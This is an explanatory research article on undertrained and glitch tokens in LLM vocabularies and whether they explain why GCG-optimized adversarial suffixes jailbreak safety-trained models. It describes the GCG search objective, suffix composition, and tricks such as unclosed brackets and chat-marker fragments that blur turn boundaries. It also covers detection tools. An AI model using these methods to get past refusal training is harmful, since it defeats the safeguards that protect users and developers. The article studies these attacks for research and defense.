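# Rare and undertrained tokens in adversarial suffixes and jailbreak strings

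## What are undertrained tokens and adversarial suffixes?

Before a large language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary of words, pieces of words, single characters and sometimes single bytes. The model learns about a token from the places where it occurs in the training text. Tokens that hardly occur there are called undertrained tokens. An adversarial suffix is a string, found by an automated search, that an attacker adds to the end of a request so that a model trained to refuse the request answers it. Most of these suffixes look like gibberish, and some contain undertrained tokens, but this alone doesn't show that those tokens make the suffixes work.

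### Where tokens come from

Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which began in 1994 as a way of compressing data. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it to split words into smaller pieces. BPE starts with a vocabulary of single characters. It counts every pair of neighboring symbols in a body of text, joins the most frequent pair into a new symbol, adds that symbol to the vocabulary and counts again. Each round adds one entry, so the designer sets the vocabulary size by choosing the number of rounds.

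The sample code in that paper runs on a list in which "low" occurs five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. No pair occurs more often than "e" and "s", which appears nine times, so the first new entry is "es". The next round joins "es" to "t" to make "est", and a few rounds later "low" is also an entry. Given "lowest", which is not on the list, the tokenizer applies the same merges in the same order and gets "low" plus "est". This made the method attractive for translation, because it can build a rare or entirely new word from common tokens.

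The token "es" stays in the vocabulary, but every "es" on the list is now part of an "est", so the token no longer occurs. The same thing happens on a larger scale in real vocabularies. GPT-2, the 2019 model whose tokenizer many later models reused, has 50,257 tokens, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss* has 201,088, according to its model card.

Inside the model each token has a number, and the number picks out a row in a table. The row is the token's input embedding, a list of several hundred to several thousand values that stands for the token from then on. Nothing in it records the spelling. The values start out arbitrary, and training adjusts them until tokens with related uses tend to lie near one another. (A second set of vectors, the output embeddings, scores each token as a candidate for the next one. Some models use one table for both jobs.)

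When a model's input and output embedding tables are separate, a training step corrects a token's input embedding only if the token appears in that step's text. Land and Bartolo (2024) explain in *Fishing for Magikarp* that an absent token's embedding stays near its starting value unless the developer applies weight decay, which shrinks the model's weights, including that embedding, toward zero during training. When a user later types the token's string, the model receives a vector that carries almost no information about it.

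### How a token misses its training

Developers usually build the tokenizer separately from the model, on a smaller body of text. If the two bodies of text differ, some tokens will be common in the tokenizer's text but nearly absent from the model's. Land and Bartolo found a pattern consistent with this among models that share vocabularies. GPT-J and Phi-2 both use GPT-2's tokenizer but were trained on different data, and both have many more undertrained tokens than GPT-2. The developers of GPT-NeoX built its tokenizer from the same dataset they used to train the model, and it has very few. OLMo uses the GPT-NeoX tokenizer with different training data and has more undertrained tokens than GPT-NeoX. These models differ in other ways too, but the pattern is hard to explain without the differences in data.

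A single document can be enough to create a token, because BPE counts occurrences and ignores where they come from. Land and Bartolo found an example in StarCoder2, a code model whose tokenizer data is public. They traced several tokens for Swiss German dialect terms to a single source file of Wordle solutions. Commercial tokenizers have had similar problems. Language Log's *OpenAI's Chinese problem* quotes an *MIT Technology Review* article reporting that Chinese spam websites had polluted the data used to train GPT-4o's tokenizer.

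The other main source is leftover fragments, such as "es" in the four-word list. Sennrich and colleagues described this in a 2015 footnote. Their vocabulary contained "safeguar", but every occurrence of it had been merged into "safeguard". They found no such case in their test data, and they left infrequent units out of the translation network anyway. In the language models that Land and Bartolo examined, the fragments remain in the vocabularies. GPT-2's vocabulary has " TheNitrome", an intermediate step in building " TheNitromeFan". Fragments can also be hard to remove, because longer tokens are built from them. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) deleted the merge that makes "rastructure" in a Qwen model, and the ordinary word "Infrastructure", previously a single token, split into three.

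Some undertrained tokens are placeholders that developers reserve for later use. Others are byte values that some vocabularies include but valid text never contains. In GPT-2, even the tab and the carriage return appear untrained, which Land and Bartolo take as a sign that the training text went through different cleaning from the text users type.

### SolidGoldMagikarp

In early 2023, Rumbelow and Watkins were working on a method for finding inputs that make a GPT model produce a chosen output, which is closely related to the search behind adversarial suffixes (*SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, 2023). As part of this work, they sorted GPT's token embeddings into clusters and looked up the token nearest the center of each, expecting it to be typical of the cluster. Instead, the same few strings kept appearing, including " SolidGoldMagikarp" and "cloneembedreportprint", with no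 visible connection to their neighbors. Many of these strings' embeddings turned out to lie unusually close to the average of all 50,257 embeddings, though Rumbelow and Watkins had first guessed, wrongly, that they were the shortest ones.

When web searches turned up little, Rumbelow and Watkins asked ChatGPT about the strings, and then asked it to repeat them. ChatGPT repeated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute" and " TheNitromeFan" as "182". An older GPT-3 model responded with evasions, spelled-out unrelated words or insults. They then tested whether GPT-3 could repeat each token in the whole vocabulary, retested the failures on ChatGPT, and ended with 374 problem tokens. They called about 133 of these "truly weird". The other 241 were "merely confused", and were mostly the endings of familiar words. For example, ChatGPT repeated "bsite" as "website" and "ignty" as "sovereignty".

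They tentatively suggested that the text used to build the vocabulary included raw web scrapings that the developers later filtered out of the training data, so the tokens barely appeared in training. They could not say why this would put the embeddings near the average. In a follow-up post, *SolidGoldMagikarp III* (2023), they traced many of the strings. SolidGoldMagikarp was a user of the Reddit forum r/counting, whose members count upward in their posts. Other strings came from the back ends of online shops, from log files of games such as Kerbal Space Program, and from a Japanese mobile game about dragons. The same post notes that people discussing the find online had begun to call the strings "glitch tokens"; the discoverers had mostly called them "weird tokens". By April, the forum where they published had an index page, LessWrong's *Glitch Tokens* (2023), which defines glitch tokens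 by their behavior, as those that "cause anomalous output".

OpenAI appears to have patched ChatGPT within days, but the phenomenon persisted. In June 2023, *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* (Willison, 2023) relayed cases of GPT-4 reading that string as "jndl" or "JDL". The string is probably part of another prolific counter's username. Tang and colleagues cite online posts about similar failures in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.

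### Rare, undertrained and mishandled

The differences between "rare", "undertrained" and "glitch" tokens matter a good deal when explaining why adversarial suffixes work, though people often use the terms interchangeably.

A token is rare if it seldom occurs in the training data, but a model may still handle it well. OLMo's developers shared counts of how often each token occurs in training, and those counts closely track how well trained the tokens' embeddings look. Land and Bartolo prompted OLMo to repeat the 2% of tokens whose embeddings looked least trained, and more than four in five passed a test that flags only severe failures.

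A token is undertrained when it has occurred so rarely in a model's training data, or never, that its embedding vector holds little or no learned meaning. The same token can be undertrained in one model but not in another. GPT-2 and GPT-J both have the token " SolidGoldMagikarp", and Land and Bartolo's test confirms it as undertrained in GPT-J but not in GPT-2. Undertrained tokens do not always cause problems. Cohere's Command R has more than 1,400 manually added emoji tokens that all appear untrained, but its tokenizer never produces them from text, so users cannot trigger them by typing.

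Glitch tokens are defined by behavior: they are tokens that a model mishandles. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, count a token as a glitch if the model fails to repeat it, spell it or give its length. In one of their examples, a missing space was enough to trigger the problem in text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The model answered sensibly when asked about the game studio Nitrome with the usual space before the name. Without the space, the tokenizer produced the single token "TheNitrome", and the model wrote about curry.

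A model can also mishandle a token that has had plenty of training. In AI21's Jamba model, the special marker for the start of a text shows every sign of having been in the training data. Yet when prompted to repeat it, the model gives it a probability of about one in a hundred million, probably because the marker appears only as input and the model never has to predict it. The number of tokens flagged also depends on the test. Tang and colleagues use repeating, spelling and counting tasks, and label about one in six entries of a Llama 3.1 vocabulary as glitch tokens, while Land and Bartolo put severely undertrained tokens at around 0.1 to 1% of a typical vocabulary. Most of that gap must be ordinary tokens whose letters the model gets wrong.

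### Refusals, jailbreaks and suffixes

A language model first learns from huge amounts of internet text, a fair share of it objectionable. Developers then fine-tune the model (train it further on a narrower goal) so that it stops producing harmful content on request. They want it to respond with a refusal, in which it declines and usually gives a reason. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model trained this way to produce the content anyway.

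Early jailbreaks were the work of people, who wrote elaborate scenarios by hand and found that they broke easily. Attempts to automate the job had mostly failed. An attacker can alter an image by tiny amounts and follow the effect on an image classifier, but there is no such thing as a slightly different token. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, got past this difficulty. Their attack leaves the user's request as it is and adds a suffix, whose tokens a search then adjusts. The search does not aim at any particular harmful answer. It aims at an opening in which the model agrees and restates the request, on the theory that a model that has begun by agreeing will generally carry on. Written out, the search minimizes

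$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\log p(x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n})$$

where $x_{1:n}$ is the whole input including the suffix, and $x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H}$ is the agreeable opening, $H$ tokens long. The smaller the loss, the more probable the opening. The search method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient or GCG, swaps one token at a time under the guidance of gradients.

The formula has no term for readability, so a typical suffix mixes word fragments, sometimes from several languages, with unclosed brackets, scraps of code, and occasionally a phrase that almost reads as an instruction. The formula also has no term for rarity. If rare tokens are common in suffixes, it is because they lowered the loss or because the search had no reason to avoid them.

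Zou and colleagues got Vicuna, an open model, to produce 99 of 100 harmful behaviors. They also optimized single suffixes on several requests and several open models at once, and these suffixes worked on commercial systems that were not used in the search. The attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that a stated judge counts as giving the attacker the wanted response, reached 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66% on Google's PaLM-2, but only 2.1% on Claude. These were all 2023 models. The transfer surprised the researchers. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, they had not set out to attack commercial chatbots, and Wang decided to try the string on ChatGPT.

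### The claim about rare tokens

The link between undertrained tokens and adversarial suffixes goes back to *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything* (Geiping, Shu and colleagues, 2024). They used GCG to induce a range of unwanted behaviors in Llama 2 chat models and counted which tokens recurred in the attack strings. Along with punctuation and pieces of chat formatting, they found several glitch tokens, which they had not been looking for. They wrote that these tokens "apparently induce behaviors that bypass intended model behavior", though the evidence at that point was only a frequency count. Land and Bartolo cited the paper when they warned that undertrained tokens might make guardrails easier to circumvent. Tang and colleagues cite Land and Bartolo, among others, for a link to unsafe output.

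The strong version of the claim is that rare tokens cause the attacks to work. On this view, the model has learned little about these tokens and its safety training has hardly covered them, so they push it into a region where refusal fails. If so, removing them should make a suffix lose most of its effect. The transfer results are some evidence against this. Vicuna's tokenizer has 32,000 entries, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 use a different one with about 100,000. The same string can therefore be split into different tokens for the GPT models, and a token that was undertrained in Vicuna may not exist in their vocabulary at all. Zou and colleagues suggest that the attacks succeed so often on GPT models because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's outputs.

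The weak form is that rare tokens appear in the strings more often than in normal writing. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025) directly supports this, reporting that most tokens in optimized prompts are rarer in the training data than those in natural-language prompts. But the weak form could hold even if the rare tokens contributed nothing to the strings' effect. People write mostly with a small set of common tokens, while a search that doesn't require readable text can draw on the rest of the vocabulary, where most of the rare tokens are.

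## Which tokens do optimized adversarial prompts contain?

Some tokens appear far more often than others in the strings that GCG finds, even though the strings look random. The frequent tokens depend partly on what the attacker wants the model to do. Most of the detailed studies examined optimized prompts with harmless aims, where the model had nothing to refuse.

### Tokens that recur in attack strings

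Geiping and colleagues first linked glitch tokens to attack strings with a frequency count that pooled every attack run in their paper. The largest share of these runs targeted Llama-2-7B-chat, a small chat model that Meta had trained heavily for safety. The attacks included jailbreaks as well as strings that made the model swear, reveal its hidden instructions, promise a customer a refund, pass on a web link or end the conversation at once.

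For this model, the frequent tokens fell into three groups. One consists of brackets and other punctuation, much of it from programming languages. Geiping and colleagues give two reasons why such tokens might help an attack. Text that looks like code can lead the model to complete a program instead of holding a conversation, which makes the rules it learned for conversation less effective. An unclosed bracket can also obscure where the user's text ends and the model's reply begins. In many of their examples, the model produced the unwanted text, closed the bracket and returned to normal behavior, as if it had been finishing the user's sentence.

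Pieces of the chat format make up another group. Llama 2's chat format uses special markers to separate the user's turn from the model's, and a fragment of one marker is among the frequent tokens. The fragment probably works like the open bracket, by making the model less able to tell whose turn it is.

The remaining group is the glitch tokens. After filtering for longer tokens, the researchers list five, including "Mediabestanden" (Dutch for "media files"), "oreferrer" (a fragment of an HTML attribute) and "WorldCat" (a library catalog). They attribute these tokens to a tokenizer built partly on repetitive web scrapes, and believe they were the first to report such tokens in a Llama vocabulary.

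This is weaker evidence of rarity than it first appears. Meta has not published Llama 2's training data, so nobody outside the company can count how often these tokens occur in it. Geiping and colleagues also report no test of whether Llama 2 can repeat the tokens, so by a behavioral definition they are only suspected glitch tokens. The main count also leaves out single-byte tokens, whose numbers are inflated because the search often needs several of them to build one unusual character.

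A frequent token is not necessarily an effective one, either. In a small experiment in *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* (2024), GCG searched for a one-token suffix against Vicuna-7B. The tokens it chose most often did raise the attack success rate, but none matched the best of the single tokens that the researchers had already tried by hand. GCG jumps between tokens without settling at this length, so the result may not carry over to ordinary suffixes, but it is still a reason not to assume that frequent tokens cause attacks to succeed. Geiping and colleagues also say that none of the mechanisms they describe, including glitch tokens, is necessary for an attack to succeed.

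The search's objective also strongly affects which tokens it finds. Geiping and colleagues searched for strings that would make Llama 2 refuse no matter what came before, and the shorter ones are full of words for weapons and crimes. Their strings for extracting a refund contain fragments of the sentence they are meant to make the chatbot say, along with the names of invented people, which the researchers read as appeals to authority. In *Augmented Adversarial Trigger Learning*, Wang and Qi (2025) changed the objective of a jailbreak search and got suffixes made up mostly of tokens related to text layout.

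Cherepanova and Zou (2024), in *Talking Nonsense*, found the same kind of dependence in a more systematic way. (This is James Zou. Andy Zou led the work that introduced GCG.) They used GCG to find 20-token prompts that make a chat model output a given sentence word for word, and called the results "Babel" prompts. Their 800 target sentences came from Wikipedia, news headlines, company emails and a collection of harmful strings, and their models were the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna. ("7B" means seven billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model.)

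On average, only about 2 of a prompt's 20 tokens came from the target text, and prompts with more of them were not significantly more successful (the correlation was 0.06). Other tokens pointed to the source of the target sentence. Prompts aimed at Wikipedia sentences often contained "wiki" or "Wikipedia", although those words appeared in none of the targets. These are ordinary, well-trained tokens, and their role is fairly easy to understand. The models had very likely seen a lot of Wikipedia in training, and the search seems to have exploited the association.

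### Comparison with ordinary text

Showing that optimized prompts use rare tokens requires the model's training data and natural prompts for comparison. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* has both for two models. It builds on "evil twins", which Melamed, McCabe and colleagues introduced in *Prompts have evil twins* (2023). An evil twin is an unreadable prompt that makes a model respond much as it would to a particular readable one.

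To find a twin, the researchers take a natural prompt $p^*$ and let the model write a number of continuations, $d_1$ to $d_n$. GCG then searches for a prompt $p$ that makes those continuations about as probable as the original did. The quantity it minimizes is an estimate of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

$$d_{KL}(p^*\|p) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\log P(d_i \mid p^*) - \log P(d_i \mid p)\right]$$

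At zero, the two prompts are interchangeable as far as the model is concerned.

The study covers 17 open models from the Gemma, Llama, Pythia, Qwen and SmolLM families, with 532 to 1,156 usable prompts for each. The researchers also trained their own small model on simple children's stories and collected 2,043 prompts for it. They gave this model a word-level tokenizer with 46,137 entries so they could see which whole words the search chose. The corpus comparison covers only the story model and Pythia-1.4B.

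The optimized prompts' lean toward rare tokens shows up in both models. These prompts also spread their use of tokens more evenly than the natural ones. The study measures this with normalized entropy, which for $V$ different tokens with frequencies $q_1$ to $q_V$ is

$$\frac{-\sum_{j} q_j \log q_j}{\log V}$$

The value is 1 when every token occurs equally often. If one of four tokens makes up 70% of a text and the others 10% each, the value is about 0.68. The story model's optimized prompts score 0.8968, compared with 0.7102 for the natural ones. For Pythia-1.4B, the scores are 0.9338 and 0.7988.

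Natural language scores low because of a few very common words. By Zipf's law, a word's frequency is roughly proportional to one over its rank, so the second most common word appears about half as often as the first, and the tenth about a tenth as often. This gives a nearly straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. The training data and the natural prompts roughly follow the law, but the optimized prompts contain visibly fewer high-frequency tokens than it predicts.

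Tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary would also score close to 1, so these figures cannot show that the search picked rare tokens for any purpose. Cherepanova and Zou compared Babel prompts with both random strings and natural prompts, using conditional entropy, the average uncertainty about a token once the one before it is known. For Llama-2-7B, it was 13.35 in random strings, 13.08 in Babel prompts and 12.06 in natural prompts. The gaps are more informative than the levels, which depend on how much text goes into the calculation. Babel prompts are slightly more ordered than random strings, lying about a fifth of the way from them to natural prompts.

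Part of that order seems to be at the very end of the prompt. *Evil twins are not that evil* (Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues, 2024) examined 208 optimized prompts for Pythia-6.9B, each ten tokens long, and searched for every pair of neighboring tokens in the Pile, the public dataset on which the Pythia models trained. Most of the pairs never occur there, but the pair formed by the prompt's last token and the first token of the model's output is about as common as pairs in natural text. So even when the individual tokens are familiar, most of their combinations are new to the model. Describing a suffix as "out of distribution" can confuse this rarity of combinations with the rarity of individual tokens in the claim about glitch tokens.

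The story model helps to separate rare tokens from undertrained ones. It lacks the two main sources of undertrained tokens, because its tokenizer was trained on the same stories as the model and its whole-word tokens leave no leftover fragments. Its optimized prompts still favor rare words, though some of those words may be so rare that the model barely learned them. *Demystifying optimized prompts* suggests that rare tokens might be undertrained and might therefore give the search a stronger signal, but doesn't test this.

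A bigger limitation is that the twins imitate ordinary instructions and passages of encyclopedia text, so there is no refusal to overcome. The largest model also has only 3 billion parameters. The result probably carries over to jailbreak suffixes to some extent, because the same search procedure produces both. But the objective had a large effect on the tokens in the other experiments, so the difference could be much larger or smaller for jailbreak suffixes than the one measured here.

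### How many of the tokens matter

GCG normally has a fixed number of positions and must put a token in each, so some filler is to be expected.

Mu, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-GCG*, measured this for actual jailbreak suffixes. Their method gives each of the $L$ tokens in a suffix a mask value $p_i$ between 0 and 1 and multiplies the token's embedding by it. The search then minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} p_i$$

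where the first term is the usual GCG loss and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second. The second term pushes all the mask values down, so a token keeps a high one only if shrinking its embedding would damage the attack. The method deletes tokens whose values fall below a threshold, and puts them back if the loss rises.

Mu and colleagues tried this on 50 requests from AdvBench, the collection of harmful requests that Zou and colleagues published along with GCG. The models were Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-2-13B-chat and Vicuna-7B. About 83% of the suffix tokens turned out to have a high impact. Pruning shortened standard GCG suffixes by an average of only 4.1% when they were 20 tokens long and 7.5% when they were 30, though in one case a 30-token suffix shrank to 18. The average attack success rate, judged by the absence of typical refusal phrases, stayed at 77% for the shorter suffixes and went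 from 81% to 78% for the longer ones. (Pruning also made the suffixes less surprising to a language model, which bears on perplexity filters.)

This result counts against the idea that a few glitch tokens account for most of the effect. If they did, most of the other tokens should be removable, but Mu and colleagues could remove very few. Rare tokens could still play a role, since many of the 83% could be rare. The study has no data on how often any of the tokens occur in training.

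Rakotonirina and colleagues got a similar proportion with a simpler method. They deleted tokens one at a time as long as the model's output stayed exactly the same. This shortened 73% of the Pythia-6.9B prompts and removed roughly 20% of the tokens overall. They could remove far more from natural prompts, an average of 61% of the tokens. The optimized prompts for OLMo-7B-Instruct, the only instruction-tuned model in the study, were the least redundant, losing an average of 0.4 tokens out of ten.

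They then replaced each surviving token with each of the 10,000 most frequent tokens in the Pile. For 76% of the tokens, at least one replacement left the output unchanged. The average number of such substitutes was 303, but the median was 15. Tokens with many substitutes seem to be fillers, where the prompt needs a token in that position but almost any would work. Those with few tend to have substitutes related in meaning, such as "Irish" for "Ireland".

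All the replacements were common tokens, so wherever one worked as well as the original, the original's effect didn't depend on its being rare. The frequency counts can't show this. About three quarters of the tokens that survived pruning could be replaced this way, although many of them were presumably common to begin with. I expect jailbreak suffixes to contain fillers too, but the experiment used harmless text from Wikipedia, and none of these studies repeated it on refusals.

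### The disagreement over punctuation

*Demystifying optimized prompts* and *Mask-GCG* seem to contradict each other on punctuation. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* scores the influence of a token by deleting it and measuring how far the model's behavior moves:

$$s_i = d_{KL}(p\|p_{-i})$$

where $p_{-i}$ is the prompt without token $i$. In most prompts one token has a far higher score than the rest, and that token is more often a punctuation mark than any other part of speech. In one example from the story model, the full stop scores 16.23 and the next token 2.75. Mu and colleagues report the opposite tendency: punctuation marks and function words get low mask values, and words with more meaning get high ones. They give no figures by type of token, so the size of the difference is unknown.

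Token position explains much of the conflict. Rakotonirina and colleagues found both patterns in the same prompts with the same measure. Digits, punctuation, code fragments and unusual characters made up 46.6% of the tokens they could delete and only 24.1% of those they had to keep, which agrees with Mu and colleagues. But they could almost never delete the last token of a prompt, whatever it was. In the examples in *Demystifying optimized prompts*, the influential punctuation mark is usually the last token, and the paper attributes its influence to that position. The model predicts each token from those before it, so the last token of the prompt has an outsized effect on how the output begins. The last token has the same effect in natural prompts.

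The different objectives probably add to this. An evil twin has to reproduce what follows a natural prompt, and many natural prompts end in a full stop. Without the full stop, the model may continue the sentence instead of starting a new one, which changes the rest of the output. In a jailbreak, the chat format normally places its own markers between the suffix and the reply, so the last token of the suffix isn't next to the output.

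If this is right, punctuation should no longer be the most common type in chat models. The breakdown by model in *Demystifying optimized prompts* is consistent with this. Punctuation is the most common type of top-ranked token in the base models, which have had no chat training, while nouns are the most common in the instruction-tuned versions. But instruction tuning changes a model in many ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the markers. Mu and colleagues tested only chat models, so their results don't allow the same comparison.

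The way a study sorts its tokens can also make an effect of position look like an effect of punctuation. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) counts every chat marker after the user's request as punctuation. It reports that in the middle layers of a Llama model, the tokens that best explain a successful jailbreak shift strongly toward punctuation, but this shift coincides with a growing emphasis on those chat markers. It found no preference for punctuation or words in the earlier layers.

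The measures are harder to compare. Deleting a token moves every later token up one place, while masking weakens the token without moving the others. Cherepanova and Zou used deletion on chat models. Removing the punctuation broke 97% of their Babel prompts, but this doesn't establish that punctuation is especially important, because the prompts are fragile in general. Removing or replacing a single token broke over 70% of them, and altering two or more broke over 90%. Most of the Llama 2 prompts contain a lot of punctuation, so stripping it usually removes several tokens at once, and removing as many other tokens might have broken just as many prompts. Their test was also strict, since a prompt failed unless the model still produced the exact sentence, whereas Mu and colleagues counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a success.

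*Mask-GCG* has a possible bias in the other direction. GCG usually starts from a row of exclamation marks and replaces them one by one, and Mu and colleagues used more exclamation marks to pad their suffixes to 30 tokens. Any that remain at the end may be ones that the search never replaced. Their low mask values would then be accurate, but would reveal little about the brackets and quotation marks that the search selected. Pruning removed a larger share of the tokens in the 30-token GCG suffixes than in the 20-token ones, which fits this explanation, though longer suffixes might contain more filler anyway.

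Position is the best supported of these explanations, but none of the studies applied both measures to the same suffixes, so we can't tell how much each factor contributes. Punctuation can be enough for an attack, since Geiping and colleagues found working strings that contain no letters.

Good evidence shows that GCG prompts use rarer tokens than natural prompts in the two models with corpus counts, and that suspected glitch tokens recur in attacks on Llama-2-7B-chat. Connecting these findings would require refusal-breaking suffixes for a model with public training data, with a frequency and an influence score for every token. Geiping and colleagues had attack strings but neither measurement. Mu and colleagues measured influence but not frequency. *Demystifying optimized prompts* measured both, but only for prompts that no model would refuse.

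## How are undertrained tokens found, and how many does a model have?

Few developers publish their training data, so outsiders usually can't count how often a token occurs in it. They can instead check the model for signs that a token was undertrained. Some methods look for these signs in the embeddings. Others test how the model handles each token, which catches a wider range of problems and gives much higher counts.

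### What training does to an unused token

Training barely changes the input embedding of a token that never occurs in the training text, but it keeps changing the token's output embedding, because the model scores every token in the vocabulary at every position.

At position $i$, the model condenses the text so far into a vector $h_i$, called a hidden state. Each token $v$ has an output embedding $w_v$, and its score is the dot product $w_v \cdot h_i$. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

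$$p_i(v) = \frac{e^{w_v \cdot h_i}}{\sum_u e^{w_u \cdot h_i}}$$

If the correct next token is $y_i$, the loss at this position is

$$-\log p_i(y_i) = -\,w_{y_i} \cdot h_i + \log \sum_u e^{w_u \cdot h_i}$$

To see how training changes $w_v$, take the derivative of the loss with respect to it. The first term gives $-h_i$ if $v$ is the correct token and zero otherwise. The second gives $p_i(v)\,h_i$ in either case. Summed over all positions, the gradient is

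$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_v} = \sum_i \left(p_i(v) - \mathbf{1}[y_i = v]\right) h_i$$

where $\mathbf{1}[y_i = v]$ is 1 when $v$ is the correct token and 0 when it isn't.

Gradient descent moves $w_v$ in the opposite direction to this gradient. When $v$ is correct, the bracket is negative and the embedding moves toward the hidden state. When $v$ is wrong, the bracket is positive and the embedding moves away. A token that is never the correct answer only ever gets the second kind of push. With learning rate $\eta$, one step changes its embedding by

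$$\Delta w_v = -\,\eta \sum_i p_i(v)\, h_i$$

Early in training, a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives each token a probability of about 1 in 50,000. At each position, the gradient for an unused token's output vector is the hidden state times that probability, so over a million positions the gradients add up to about 20 times the average hidden state. This total is nearly the same for every unused token because their probabilities are nearly the same, so their vectors all drift in roughly the same direction. The updates shrink as the probabilities approach zero, but by then the shared drift can outweigh the vectors' random starting values, especially if weight decay has shrunk those values.

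Land and Bartolo base one of their indicators on this result. Their working hypothesis is that during training, the model learns to use the shared direction as a constant, which lets it reliably give very low scores to tokens that are never correct.

### From embeddings to a list of tokens

Their method first uses the tokenizer to decode each token to text and encode the text again. They leave out any token that comes back as a different one, since no user can produce it by typing. They also leave out tokens that hold only part of a character, since these can't go into a prompt as text.

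The next step ranks the remaining tokens by how undertrained their embeddings look. If the model has separate input and output embedding tables, the ranking uses the norm (length) of each token's input embedding. A norm near zero suggests that weight decay shrank the embedding without training on that token to offset it.

Models that use one table for both jobs need the other indicator. Land and Bartolo take a set of tokens that are almost certainly unused, such as placeholders or bytes that never occur in valid text, and average their output embeddings to get a reference vector $u_{\text{ref}}$. They then measure each token's cosine distance from it:

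$$C_i = 1 - \frac{w_i \cdot u_{\text{ref}}}{\|w_i\|\,\|u_{\text{ref}}\|}$$

The distance is 0 for an embedding that points in the same direction as the reference and 1 for one at a right angle to it, so a small distance suggests an unused token. In some models, all the embeddings share a component that might hide the difference. Removing it had little effect. For Command R, the number of confirmed tokens fell from 306 to 302 or 301, depending on the removal method.

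The ranking has no natural cutoff, so the last step is to test the 2% of tokens that look least trained. Land and Bartolo use three prompts that make it very easy for the model to repeat a token. One shows a device repeatedly echoing its input, another shows an assistant starting its answers with the phrase it was asked about, and the third repeats the token many times. The model generates three tokens for each prompt. A candidate counts as undertrained only if its probability stays below 1% at every step of all three prompts.

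On OLMo, a test of the whole vocabulary flagged 191 of 49,575 tokens, compared with 175 when only the 993 top-ranked candidates were tested. Testing the top-ranked 2% of tokens therefore found about nine in ten of the severe cases.

The number of confirmed tokens varies widely between models. GPT-NeoX 20B has 10, Mistral 7B has 53 and Llama 3 8B has 556. Gemma 2B has 3,161, although Gemma 7B, with the same vocabulary, has only 800. For Qwen1.5 32B, 2,450 of the 2,966 candidates were confirmed. Because that share is so high, there are probably more undertrained tokens beyond the 2% cutoff.

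Llama 2 7B has only 20 undertrained tokens. They include "Mediabestanden" and "oreferrer", two of the suspected glitch tokens that Geiping and colleagues found in their attack strings, so the suspicion was right for these two.

Embedding norms are a less reliable guide to undertrained tokens in some newer models. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* (Finke, 2025) plotted the embedding norms of OpenAI's open model. About 936 tokens had very low norms, but almost all were reserved placeholders or single bytes. Chinese tokens from spam and adult websites, which are far more likely to appear in a prompt, had some of the highest norms.

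Finke then asked OpenAI's models to translate the 50 Chinese tokens with the highest norms and to name their language. The models recognized some tokens and consistently failed on others, while Claude 4 always answered correctly. Recognized tokens tended to have more search hits on GitHub (the rank correlation was 0.448), which suggests that the others appeared less often in training, or never. Weight decay should have given unseen tokens low norms, and Finke has no firm explanation for why it didn't. A commenter on the post warned that many factors affect the norm. A low norm is still good evidence that a token is undertrained, but a high norm doesn't rule out undertraining.

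### Clusters, activations and entropy

GlitchHunter, Li and colleagues' detection tool, uses the distances between token embeddings. It links each token to its 50 nearest neighbors, with stronger links between closer tokens, then divides this network into clusters with a standard community-detection algorithm. It tests about 5% of the tokens in each cluster and keeps the clusters whose samples contain glitch tokens. It then rebuilds the network from those clusters and repeats the process until it discards no more clusters.

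Across eight models, over 99% of the tokens the detection method returned were glitch tokens by Li and colleagues' definition. The method found 63% of all such tokens in less than a quarter of the time needed to test the full vocabulary.

GlitchProber, which Zhang, Bai and colleagues published in 2024, looks inside the model as it reads a token. It needs a sample of tokens already labeled as glitch or normal. For these it records the hidden states and attention outputs (the signals that carry information between positions), compresses them to a few dimensions and trains a classifier to separate the two groups. The classifier then labels the rest of the vocabulary. It can only be as good as the test that supplied its labels, so it can't settle what should count as a glitch token. (GlitchProber also has a repair function.)

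Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchMiner*, look for tokens that leave the model unsure what to write. They ask it to repeat a token $t$ and begin the answer for it, up to the opening quotation mark, so that the next token should be $t$. They then compute $H(t)$, the entropy of the model's prediction, which is low when the model puts nearly all the probability on one token and high when it spreads the probability over many. Computing it for every token would take as many runs of the model as there are tokens, so Wu and colleagues estimate most values from a gradient. Starting from a token $c$ whose entropy they have computed, they use

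$$\hat{H}(t) \approx H(c) + \nabla H(c) \cdot (e_t - e_c)$$

where $e_t$ and $e_c$ are the input embeddings. The estimate gets worse with distance, so they apply it only to the 32 nearest neighbors of $c$. They test the eight with the highest estimates, and the one whose actual entropy is highest becomes the next starting point. GCG relies on a similar estimate to choose replacement tokens, but applies it to the whole vocabulary.

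Wu and colleagues count a token as a glitch only if the model's first choice is wrong in three different repetition prompts. By this standard, GlitchMiner's first 2,000 candidates contained an average of 980 glitch tokens across ten models, compared with 886 for Land and Bartolo's simpler ranking. The difference was largest on Llama-2-7B-chat (532 to 186), while Land and Bartolo's ranking did slightly better on Qwen2.5-7B. Glitch tokens had higher average entropy than normal ones in every model, but GlitchMiner's entropy-based search could still miss a token that a model confidently mistakes for another word.

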